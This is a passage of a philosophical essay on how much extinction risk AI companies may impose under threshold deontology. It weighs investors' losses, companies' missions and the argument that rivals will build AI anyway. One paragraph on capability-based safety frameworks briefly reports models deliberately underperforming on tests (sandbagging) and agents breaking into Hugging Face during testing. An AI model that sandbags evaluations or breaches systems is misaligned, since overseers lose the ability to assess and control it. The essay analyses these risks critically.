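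The two bargains differ greatly for a threshold deontologist. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Learning the origin of the universe would not save any lives, whereas averting other dangers could. In a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson estimated the actual risk, which is a separate question from how much risk he would accept. He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On those numbers, AI might save about as many people as it kills. That could satisfy a consequentialist, but it falls far short of fifty lives saved for each one taken, let alone a thousand.

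A Faust parameter also measures only the risk one person would accept, not the risk she may impose on other people. Häggström does not reveal his own parameter, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it.

He also warns against applying the number to one product at a time. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 and for each of its rivals. Suppose each release has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98 to the power of *n*, which is about 82% after ten releases and first drops below half, to about 49%, after 35.

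The risks of successive releases may not be independent. If the 2% reflects doubt about whether a single method of control works on every model, then surviving the first release is good evidence that the next ones are safe, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But newer models tend to be more capable, so a method that controlled one may fail on its successor. In any case, Aaronson offered his 2% as a risk to accept in exchange for answers to all the great questions, which doesn't justify taking the same risk again for every new chatbot.

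### What a ratio threshold implies

A threshold deontologist can calculate the highest risk of extinction that any benefit could justify, rather than just naming a number she would accept. This limit follows by simple arithmetic from the rule for discounting by probability and a required ratio of lives saved to lives taken, though none of the writers above proposes it.

Let *r* be the number of people an act must save for each person it kills, and let *N* be the number of people alive. A company that adds a probability *p* of killing everyone causes *p* × *N* expected deaths, so it has to save at least *r* × *p* × *N* people in expectation. Suppose it does this by lowering the chance of some equally deadly catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a rival's more dangerous AI. If it lowers that chance by *s*, it saves *s* × *N* people in expectation, so *N* cancels out and the requirement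 is *s* ≥ *r* × *p*.

The company cannot remove more than all of the other danger, so *s* is at most one, and *p* therefore cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a ratio of a thousand to one, no benefit of this kind could justify adding more than a 0.1% chance of extinction.

| People an act must save for each one it kills | Highest extinction risk the rule could permit | Reduction in another extinction risk needed to justify adding 0.01% | Reduction needed to justify adding 1% |
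|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.02 points | 2 points |
| 50 | 2% | 0.5 points | 50 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 points | Impossible |

The highest permitted risk applies only if everyone would otherwise certainly die and the company can prevent it. If the danger it would prevent is only 10% likely, the company may add at most a tenth of the risk given in the table, or 0.01% at a threshold of a thousand to one. Companies must also share this limit, since two companies cannot both take full credit for averting the same catastrophe.

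Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is for the danger from AI in general, whereas *p* is only the risk that one company adds. His figure is far above the limit at either fifty or a thousand to one, but a company responsible for a hundredth of a 10% risk would add 0.1%. That is exactly the limit at a thousand to one, and to justify it the company would have to save humanity from certain extinction.

The limit is this strict only because extinction would kill everyone and leave nobody else to save. By contrast, a system with a 10% chance of killing a million people causes 100,000 expected deaths. If the threshold is a thousand lives saved per expected death, its makers would need to save 100 million people, which is a very large number but possible.

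### What would break the limit

The fewer people who must be saved to justify killing one, the higher the risk of extinction a company could justify. Most of the participants who judged Bob's missile defence case accepted killing one person to save two, and at that ratio a company could in principle justify a 50% risk. Nagel's illustrative figure of fifty gives a limit of 2%, which is also Aaronson's Faust parameter. The argument therefore still faces the old difficulty of saying where the threshold lies, but this matters less when a risk is very large. Someone who believes that a company is adding a 10% chance of extinction can condemn it at any ratio above ten to one.

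The limit also assumes that the ratio stays the same however many people die, which Wonnell denied. On the gently bent curve fitted earlier to his judgments, an act that killed eight billion people would have to save about 129 people for each one killed, compared with a thousand for each if it killed ten. That raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.8%. An additive rule, under which an act had to save only a thousand more people than it killed, would remove nearly all protection. A thousand is tiny compared with eight billion, so the company would need to remove barely more risk than it added.

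Future generations could also invalidate the limit, though less obviously. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If we give the same extra weight to deaths the company causes in present and later generations, both sides of the comparison grow together and the limit is unchanged. But a deontologist may say that people who will never exist have no claim against being killed, so their absence is a loss but the company does not wrong them.

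On this view, the lives of the eight billion people alive now count a thousand times as much if the company's own system kills them, while the 10¹⁶ future lives count once however humanity ends. Because future people so outnumber present ones, an extinction that the company causes is only about 1.0008 times as bad as one it fails to prevent. The company could therefore justify its risk by removing very slightly more danger than it adds, and the constraint protecting everyone alive today would have almost no effect.

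Häggström considers appealing to distant generations an impractical detour, since the prospect of everyone now alive being killed is reason enough to act. A threshold deontologist has a stronger reason to avoid this appeal, because counting future people makes it easier to justify endangering the present population, even though writers usually count them to make extinction look worse.

A further exception applies when the people put at risk would otherwise face a greater danger. Suppose everyone faces a 50% chance of dying in some other catastrophe, and a company can eliminate that danger by creating a 1% risk of its own. Everyone's chance of dying would fall from 50% to 1%, but a thousand-to-one rule would still forbid this, because the company would have to remove 1,000 percentage points of risk, which is impossible. Many deontologists would allow it, as they would allow a vaccination programme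 that makes each person safer but kills a few as a side effect. The ratio was supposed to protect people from being sacrificed for others, and here the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit. The company might therefore only have to reduce everyone's risk. But it would have to show that the other danger was real, and that its own risk would replace that danger instead of adding to it.

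### How official limits compare

Regulators in other industries have had to choose numerical thresholds for risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industry should not normally expose any member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000. It regarded a risk of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In 1986, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that the risk of a reactor accident quickly killing someone living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents.

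A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is a risk of about 1% a year for each person. That is a hundred times the British maximum, and everyone on Earth would bear it. Axios makes the same point by imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people might die together, so the British regulator also suggested treating an accident that kills at least fifty people as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For an accident that kills exactly fifty, this allows an average of one death a century. If we held human extinction to the same average, the limit would be about one in 800 billion a year. The regulator never meant its rule to cover extinction, and nobody could verify a probability so small. But the comparison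 suggests that even the 0.1% limit derived above is generous by the standards of ordinary safety regulation.

An operator whose risk falls below a British limit must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, unless it is already negligible. This resembles Thomson's condition that an agent must use a harmless alternative if there is one, however much good the harmful act would do. An AI company that somehow met a numerical limit would likewise need to explain why it could not achieve the same good more safely.

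### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have written policies that use the word "threshold" in another sense. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and notes that Anthropic and Google have similar ones. OpenAI would test a model's abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. It would rate the model low, medium, high or critical in each area. The highest of these became the model's overall rating, which determined what OpenAI would allow itself to do with the model, including whether it could release it.

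The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards or restrictions when a model can do something dangerous. They don't measure how likely a catastrophe is once the safeguards are in place, how many people would die, or what good the model would do, and a moral threshold depends on all of these. Suppose a company adds enough protection to satisfy its own policy, and the moral threshold requires it to remove fifty times as much risk as it imposes. If the remaining chance of extinction is 0.01%, the company must reduce other extinction risks by half a percentage point, but if it is 1%, the company must reduce them by fifty points. The policy could permit release in both cases. A model below every capability threshold might also add a small risk that still needs a justification.

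Capability tests may help a company estimate the risk, but Häggström doubts they can establish that it is small. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release, and people kept discovering new abilities in earlier models for months. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 update to its framework listed sandbagging among the capabilities the company was not yet testing for. Running a model to test it can also be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

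## Can investors' losses or forgone profits count towards the threshold?

The threshold rules discussed so far weigh lives against lives. Investors stand to lose money, so we need to know whether money counts towards the threshold at all before asking how much would justify endangering the public.

Moore's view might allow investors' losses or forgone profits to count, since on Alexander's account it gives gains some weight, though less than averted horrors. *Law, Economics, and Morality* also allows constraints to be overridden when enough good or bad is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only dire consequences, and on that definition even an enormous gain might not count.

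### Losses, and gains not made

Suppose the bystander Janik finds has a key inside him instead of a detonator, and the key opens a vault with enough money to give everyone from Washington to Boston $10,000. Very few people would let Janik kill him for the money. Many would if the vault held the only cure for a disease about to kill a million people. The money and the cure are both gains, since people do not yet have either, but people will be much worse off without the cure. Calling a benefit a gain therefore does not settle how much it counts.

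It is also hard to say which investors have lost something and which have only missed a gain. In March 2026 OpenAI sold shares at a price that valued the whole company at $852 billion. In November it closed the first part of another round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Suppose that OpenAI withholds a dangerous product and its valuation falls back to $852 billion. Ignoring the special terms of each round, a March investor could still sell for what she paid, while a November investor would have lost almost a third of his money. If only losses counted, the case for releasing the product would grow stronger whenever shares changed hands at a higher price.

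We can avoid this by asking how much the money would improve a person's life and how badly her life would go without it. Alex Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, measures claims on public health resources this way. A claim is stronger the more meeting it would improve someone's health and the worse her health would otherwise be. If we apply his measure to money, a rich investor has a weak claim whether she loses a million dollars or fails to make it. A pensioner who needs the growth she expected from her investments to heat her home has a much stronger one.

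### Can many small losses add up?

A single investor's loss is rarely nearly as bad as a death, so the case for counting investors' losses depends on adding many of them together. T. M. Scanlon gives an example against this kind of adding in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must free him now instead of waiting for the match to end, however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. Hart points out that if we simply add everything up, enough people with a passing itch would also outweigh Jones.

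In *Are there irrelevant utilities?* (1998), Frances Kamm asks when we should disregard lesser goods altogether. In her best-known example, we can save either A's life or B's life, and saving B would also let us cure C's sore throat. She thinks A should still have an equal chance of being saved. In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve discusses Kamm's principle for larger numbers, which is that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save another person's life. Since each person would have this duty, the number of sore throats makes no difference.

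Voorhoeve's own rule is that a claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. Claims that count can be added together. To test whether a claim is close enough, he imagines having the weaker claim himself, and caring about himself as much as morality allows and about strangers as little as it allows. The claim counts if he could then permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Someone about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent it, even if those resources could have saved a stranger's life, so preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving a life. But no number of headaches can take priority over a life, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

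Many people seem to agree. In Voorhoeve's online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave his pair of answers and only 5% thought that any number of headaches could outweigh a life. He warns that the sample was not representative. Voorhoeve and Luptakova (2021), in *How Do People Balance Death Against Lesser Burdens?*, put similar dilemmas to a representative sample of 389 people in Britain. An overwhelming majority held views that did not fit the standard principles for health spending, which allow enough very minor burdens to outweigh a death. But half did not always give priority to the more severe condition either, so the public does not hold Voorhoeve's view in any simple form.

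On his rule, modest portfolio losses do not count against a death. An investor ought to give up $500 of her savings if that would save a stranger, so her $500 loss is irrelevant, however many other investors would lose the same amount. But most of us do not think that a woman of seventy must give up everything she has to live on to save one stranger. Ruinous losses like hers therefore count, and enough of them could in principle outweigh a death.

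We should use Voorhoeve's test to decide which losses count, and let the high ratio deal with the difference between harming people and failing to help them. Ruined pensioners then count, but there would have to be a great many of them for each person the company might kill. Since the company endangers people instead of merely failing to help them, we might try to exclude a ruined pensioner with a stricter test, which asks whether she could kill a stranger to keep her savings. But that comes close to Thomson's condition that one person's gain must be enough on its own, which rules out killing even to save a billion people.

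### Objections to the limit

Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that we already let small benefits outweigh deaths. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives, yet most people do not think it is wrong to allow faster driving, which mostly gives us convenience. He also argued that preventing one death seems less important than preventing some very large number of slightly lesser harms, which seems less important than preventing an even larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. If "more important than" carries over from step to step, enough headaches are worse than a death.

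Someone who limits aggregation has to break this chain somewhere. On Voorhoeve's rule, each harm can be close enough to the next even though the last is not close enough to the first. The rule then cannot rank all these harms on one scale, which many philosophers regard as a serious problem.

Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) uses risk to argue against such limits. In a simple version of the problem, each of a million people is about to have a migraine and also has a one in a million chance of dying from something else. We can protect each person from only one of these. Each could reasonably choose the migraine treatment, but if we give it to everyone, on average one person will die so that a million can avoid migraines.

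Horton has also argued that limits on aggregation go wrong when we combine choices. Suppose we count a death as 100 units and a case of paralysis as 40, and that a lost finger is close enough to paralysis to count against it but not close enough to death. We should then save two people from death rather than one, and ten million people from losing a finger rather than three from paralysis. Now suppose we can save either both groups we favoured or both groups we rejected. The fingers no longer count, because someone on the other side faces death. That leaves 200 units against 220, so we should save the groups we rejected. Voorhoeve's 2015 paper sets aside cases like this, in which only some of the claims on one side are relevant. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends limits on aggregation against Horton, but accepts that his argument narrows the range of acceptable views.

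These objections make it hard to state the limit precisely, but they support investors' claims less than they first seem to. Speed limits and migraine treatments are attractive because the people who might die also get the benefit. A farmer with no shares in OpenAI gets none of its profits. Even an investor may be worse off overall. Someone who has $1,000 in the company and would pay $2,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of being killed should want the company to hold back a release that would add that much risk.

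Risk does give investors one real argument. A claim against a one in 10,000 chance of death is much weaker than a claim against certain death, and may be no stronger than a claim to keep a thousand dollars. If we discount people's claims by probability before comparing them, many modest losses become relevant again. The farmer could answer that we should compare claims against death itself, because he and everyone else will actually die if the catastrophe happens. Even if investors win this argument, they still have to show that their losses add up to more than everyone else's risks.

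### The best case for investors

Some of the money belongs to people who are not rich. T. Rowe Price, which manages many Americans' retirement savings, invested in November. Nairametrics reports that OpenAI was also working with banks to raise money from retail investors. The $122 billion round in March included about $3 billion from individual investors, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026).

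Losing money can also shorten lives, because poorer people eat worse, live in more dangerous places and put off seeing a doctor. Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1999 that every $15 million of regulatory costs leads to about one extra death. At that rate, a $1.4 trillion loss would cause about 93,000 deaths, or roughly half that number after adjusting for inflation. Those deaths would easily pass Voorhoeve's test. But the estimate is for costs spread across the population, and the wealthiest shareholders would be unlikely to eat worse or put off seeing a doctor because of their losses.

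Governments also put a price on risks to life. A transport department has to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building, and it cannot spend its whole budget on one road. Wonnell cites a passage by Zamir and Medina on giving lives "lexical priority" over money, meaning that no sum could outweigh a life. A department that followed this rule would have to keep building barriers as long as another one might save somebody.

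Government officials use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $14.2 million as the current official figure. An investor can reasonably ask why her money should count for nothing against risks to life when governments routinely weigh the two.

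### The calculation

At $14.2 million each, the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was seeking is worth about 98,600 statistical lives. The lower valuation it obtained in November is worth about 88,000. The higher figure is the more generous to investors, and we can be more generous still by supposing that they would lose all of it if the company held back. If releasing a system might kill all eight billion people alive, the comparison is as follows:

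| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Cost at $14.2 million each | Cost as a multiple of $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $114 billion | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $1.1 trillion | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $11 trillion | 8 |
| 1% | 80 million | $1,136 trillion | 811 |
| 10% | 800 million | $11,360 trillion | 8,114 |

The release's expected benefits and harms are equal when the chance of extinction is about one in 81,000. Above that, the release fails a cost-benefit test even without a constraint against killing. A threshold of fifty lives for each expected death lowers the limit to about one in four million. The constraint therefore changes the conclusion only for risks between those two figures, and nearly everyone in the industry who has given a probability puts the danger from AI far above both. An individual company is responsible for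 only part of that danger, but even a thousandth of a 10% risk is one in 10,000, which is still above both limits.

Changing the price of a life makes little difference. The figure is American, and people in poorer countries have less to spend on avoiding risks, but even at a tenth of the price, the limit would be about one in 8,100. To justify a 1% risk, the company would have to value each life at no more than $17,500. Officials disagree about the right price. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission drafted guidance that would double the adult figure for children, Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach (Federal Register, 2026). Doubling the figure for everyone would only halve the acceptable risk.

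A better objection to using the official price at all is that it is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and nobody would agree to certain death for $14.2 million. People also tend to want more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an old one. Both points suggest that the table understates the cost of a large risk, so correcting it would weaken the investors' position.

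The valuation overstates what society would lose. If customers moved to Anthropic, some of the loss to OpenAI's shareholders would be a gain to Anthropic's. Much of the valuation is also a bet on future profits. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Expectations of future profits can fall quickly. In early November, some investors valued Anthropic's planned stock market listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). The difference is worth 35,000 statistical lives, but nobody thinks the drop was as bad as 35,000 deaths.

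Cost-benefit analysis protects people much less when the possible catastrophe is smaller than extinction, so the constraint and the limit on aggregation make a great deal of difference in those cases. A 1% chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, valued at $142 billion at the official price, or about a tenth of the valuation. Cost-benefit analysis would therefore let the company run a risk of almost 10% of killing a million people to save its investors' money. A fifty-to-one threshold would reduce the maximum risk to about 0.2%, and if modest losses do not count against deaths, they could not justify even that risk.

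### The Ford Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s, is the usual example of a company trading lives for profit. Its fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit the Pinto from behind. In the popular story, Ford chose not to fix the tank because it calculated that paying damages to burned customers would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on the fix.

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, explains that the memo behind this story dealt with fuel leaks when cars roll over, not rear-end collisions, and covered all American cars and light trucks, not just the Pinto. Two Ford employees wrote it in 1973, and Ford sent it to the federal safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks. The employees estimated that fitting 12.5 million vehicles with an $11 part would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180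 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, benefits they valued at $49.5 million in total. They valued each death at $200,000, a figure that came from the regulator and was meant to represent the cost to society, not what Ford would pay in court.

So the memo is an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the kind governments ask for, and its conclusion depended heavily on the value it placed on a life. At today's value of $14.2 million, the same analysis would favour the rule, because the 180 deaths alone would cost about $2.6 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion for the parts in today's money.

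Ford was still at fault. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned as a boy in a Pinto fire. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981. It found evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the tank was dangerous, could have made it safer cheaply, and put off doing so to save money. In a separate case in 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide.

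The difference between the memo and the court's findings matters for AI companies. A regulator that puts a dollar value on lives is comparing costs and benefits to the public, and it is supposed to give everyone's the same weight. The court found that Ford's managers were comparing other people's lives with the company's own money. A company that cites its investors' stakes to justify endangering the public is doing what the court condemned, even if it uses the regulator's dollar value for a life.

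### Do investors have a claim to the money?

Investors chose to put their money at risk. Before it restructured in 2025, OpenAI warned its investors that they could lose everything, and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Investors can also spread their money over hundreds of companies, so that losing one costs them little, whereas the people they endanger have only one life each. Neither point applies fully to a retired teacher whose pension fund bought the shares without asking her. Her claim, though, is mainly against the people who manage her pension. If they put too much of it into one company, it is hard to see why strangers should face a risk of death to make up for that.

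Another problem is that the company can increase its investors' stakes by raising more money. At the official price, OpenAI's valuation was worth 60,000 statistical lives in March and 88,000 in November. If the whole amount counted, the company would have gained a justification for 28,000 more expected deaths in under eight months without making anybody safer. Alexander's police use the same tactic with the man in the wheelchair. It fails here too if we judge the whole plan, including the fundraising, because nobody would have lost this money if they had never invested it in endangering people.

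We can say that investors have no independent right to the profits, but it would be circular to say they have no right to them because the risk is wrong, since whether it is wrong is what we are trying to decide. A man who wants to tip his poisonous chemical into the river may go bankrupt if he has to dispose of it safely. That is sad for him, and perhaps a reason for the state to help, but few of us would count his bankruptcy as a reason for using the river.

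Milton Friedman, probably the best-known defender of shareholders, would not have added it either. In a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*, he argued that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, "so long as it stays within the rules of the game". He thought that executives who spend shareholders' money on good causes are spending what is not theirs. But he also said that they must follow the basic rules of society, including ethical custom as well as law. On his view, an executive who withholds a product because it might kill people is therefore not giving away shareholders' money, because her duty to them covers only what she can earn within the rules.

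His proviso rules out profit as a reason for breaking the rules, but it does not specify which risks break them, and there is still little law on advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also cannot claim that the law forces them to put shareholders first, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Either company could still say that it needs profits to pay for its mission, but then the mission would have to justify the risk.

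## Can a company's mission reach the threshold?

AI companies usually defend their work by appealing to its mission, and they make three different claims. They say that AI will bring great benefits, such as cures for disease and faster economic growth, that it will protect humanity from other catastrophes, and that less careful rivals will build it anyway, so careful people should build it first. OpenAI leads with benefits. Its 2018 charter states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic relies more on the claim about rivals. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it calls its strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier.

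A company needs different evidence for each claim. The promise of cures could justify some risk even if there were only one AI company in the world, while the claim about rivals would fail if the rivals all agreed to stop. A company that doesn't separate the claims can answer an objection to one by switching to another.

### How much risk are the benefits worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. That multiple rises as they get richer, so they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth. With these numbers, they should stop using AI when the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided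 by the annual risk.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start under either assumption.

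Jones also asks how large a single, immediate risk of extinction would be worth taking. On the second assumption about money, a year of life at today's American standard is worth six units, and a year with unlimited wealth is worth only seven. Growth of 10% a year then justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and instant unlimited wealth justifies 7.1%. But if the AI also halves death rates, so that people live an average of 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, and extra years don't lose value as extra money does.

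In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, therefore raises life expectancy if *x*, the chance that it kills everyone, is below 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

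A company could also wait and make the system safer, though people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that one should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*). Here *m*₀ is the annual chance of dying before the launch (2.5%), *m*₁ is the annual chance afterwards (0.07%), and *k* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The acceptable risk is 18.6% if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and 3.4% if it removes half.

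The 2.5% figure probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years an average person has left, but most of those deaths will come late.

In his more elaborate models, the best strategy is usually to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He does not present this as policy advice, and he leaves out future generations. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still expected people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration, although the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

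### Adding a constraint

Jones and Bostrom both count a death the company causes the same as a death from disease. Bostrom notes that we could read his risk figure as the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, because the survivors would live so long. This would be Transplant on a global scale. Bostrom does not recommend such a launch. His later models make extra years count for less as lives get longer, but none of them gives extra weight to killing.

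We can add that weight ourselves. Let *G* be what people would gain if the AI worked, as a multiple of what they have now. Bostrom's 1,400 years would add 1,360 years to the 40 they already have, so *G* is 34. People face a chance *x* of losing what they have and a chance 1 − *x* of gaining *G*. If losses that the company causes count *r* times as much as gains, the risk is acceptable when *r* × *x* is no more than (1 − *x*) × *G*, so the highest acceptable *x* is *G* / (*G* + *r*).

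| What the AI would bring | Limit with no constraint | Limit at 50 to one | Limit at 1,000 to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth (Jones) | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate (Jones) | 29% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 1,400 years of life (Bostrom) | 97% | 40% | 3.3% |

Growth alone justifies very little risk once a constraint applies, and a deontologist who refuses to weigh small gains against deaths would allow even less. Bostrom's argument justifies much more. At a threshold of a thousand to one, it permits a risk 33 times the 0.1% ceiling derived earlier from lives saved and lives taken. That ceiling assumes each person can be saved from death only once, whereas the extra years of life in Bostrom's argument amount to saving each person 34 times.

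### Are deaths from disease a harm to avert?

If Moore is right that averting something horrible counts for more than making people better off, we need to know which of these AI would do. A death from cancer at forty is horrible, and Thomson gives a danger from nature the same weight as a danger from a villain. The five patients in Transplant are also dying of disease. Their deaths count, but Leona must let them die because there are too few of them to reach the threshold. So a cure would avert a harm to people who are dying of disease now, even though the company did not make them ill.

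The years between 100 and 1,400 are harder to classify. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. He thinks long lives seem unattractive mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness. Even so, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in a study he cites would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He is probably right that the extra centuries would be good for people. But on Voorhoeve's measure, someone who will otherwise die in comfort at ninety has a weaker claim than someone who will otherwise die at forty. It seems reasonable to count each rescue from death once, however long the person then lives, and that restores the lower ceiling.

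The alternative to launching now is also more likely to be a delay than a permanent ban. By launching a year early, a company can at best save the 62 million people who would have died during that year. With no constraint, saving them would justify an extra 0.8% chance of extinction. Under a fifty-to-one rule, it would justify about one chance in 6,400, and under a thousand-to-one rule, about one in 129,000. So if another year of safety work would lower the risk by even 0.02 percentage points, a company bound by the fifty-to-one rule has to wait. This calculation favors the company, because it assumes that the AI would end all deaths on the day of its launch.

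Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. If he is right, the company may not need to meet a high ratio, since many deontologists allow a risk that leaves everyone it affects safer. Launching might do that compared with never building superintelligence, but it does not compared with waiting ten years. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying in that time, so if the delay cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, she should want it. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year has a 65% chance of dying before the later launch, so an early launch would endanger the 20-year-old for his benefit.

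Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He argues that giving priority to the worse off favours launching sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But a rule about who should benefit first does not justify endangering one patient to treat another, and a surgeon needs the patient's consent however good the odds are.

### Averting other catastrophes

Bostrom also expects superintelligence to protect humanity from war, new bioweapons and other dangers. Moore's threshold was meant for reasons of this kind, and if AI removed more danger than it added, everyone might be safer. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom summarises, compares the danger of launching AI with the danger that builds up from other sources while we wait. On this model, roughly, we should keep waiting as long as a year of safety work raises the odds of a safe launch by more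 than the year's other dangers lower our chance of surviving until then. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The constraint makes the gamble much harder to justify. Suppose the other dangers pose a combined 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Without the constraint, a company should wait only while another year's work would lower its own risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. With a threshold of fifty to one, it has to keep waiting as long as another year's work would lower that risk by more than about 0.002 points.

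The company also has to say which catastrophe it will avert, and AI may be part of the cause. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, and he sees this as a reason to keep any pause short. A company that sold such systems cannot take full credit for building a stronger one that prevents the harm they make possible. As with Alexander's police, we should judge the whole plan, including the danger the company created at the start.

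### If rivals will build it anyway

Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), explained why he was taking a job at Anthropic even though he thinks the technology it is building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He does not think medical and economic gains currently justify anyone in developing superintelligence, and he thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else might build it instead. He also thinks no private company, including Anthropic, should ever have the power to endanger everyone alive in this way.

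Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, thinks most people would not accept even this justification. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he imagines the public learning that the company had defended itself by saying others were already endangering everyone, so "our relative contribution to the omnicide was low". He doubts this would calm anybody, because he thinks ordinary moral intuitions are more deontological than that.

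Anthropic's defenders reply that if a murderer holds back, his victim lives, but if Anthropic holds back, another company may cause the same catastrophe. Critics answer that a person who discovers several plots to kill Bob may not add a plot of his own, even one less likely to succeed. The critics are right about that case, since a further plot puts Bob in more danger. But most of us would not object if someone took a contract to kill Bob in order to bungle it, because what matters is whether his involvement makes Bob safer.

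Defenders also mention nuclear weapons, which few people think a country must give up while its enemies keep theirs. Samin thinks the comparison fails because two countries with nuclear weapons have good reason not to use them, while two AI companies have commercial reasons to keep developing AI.

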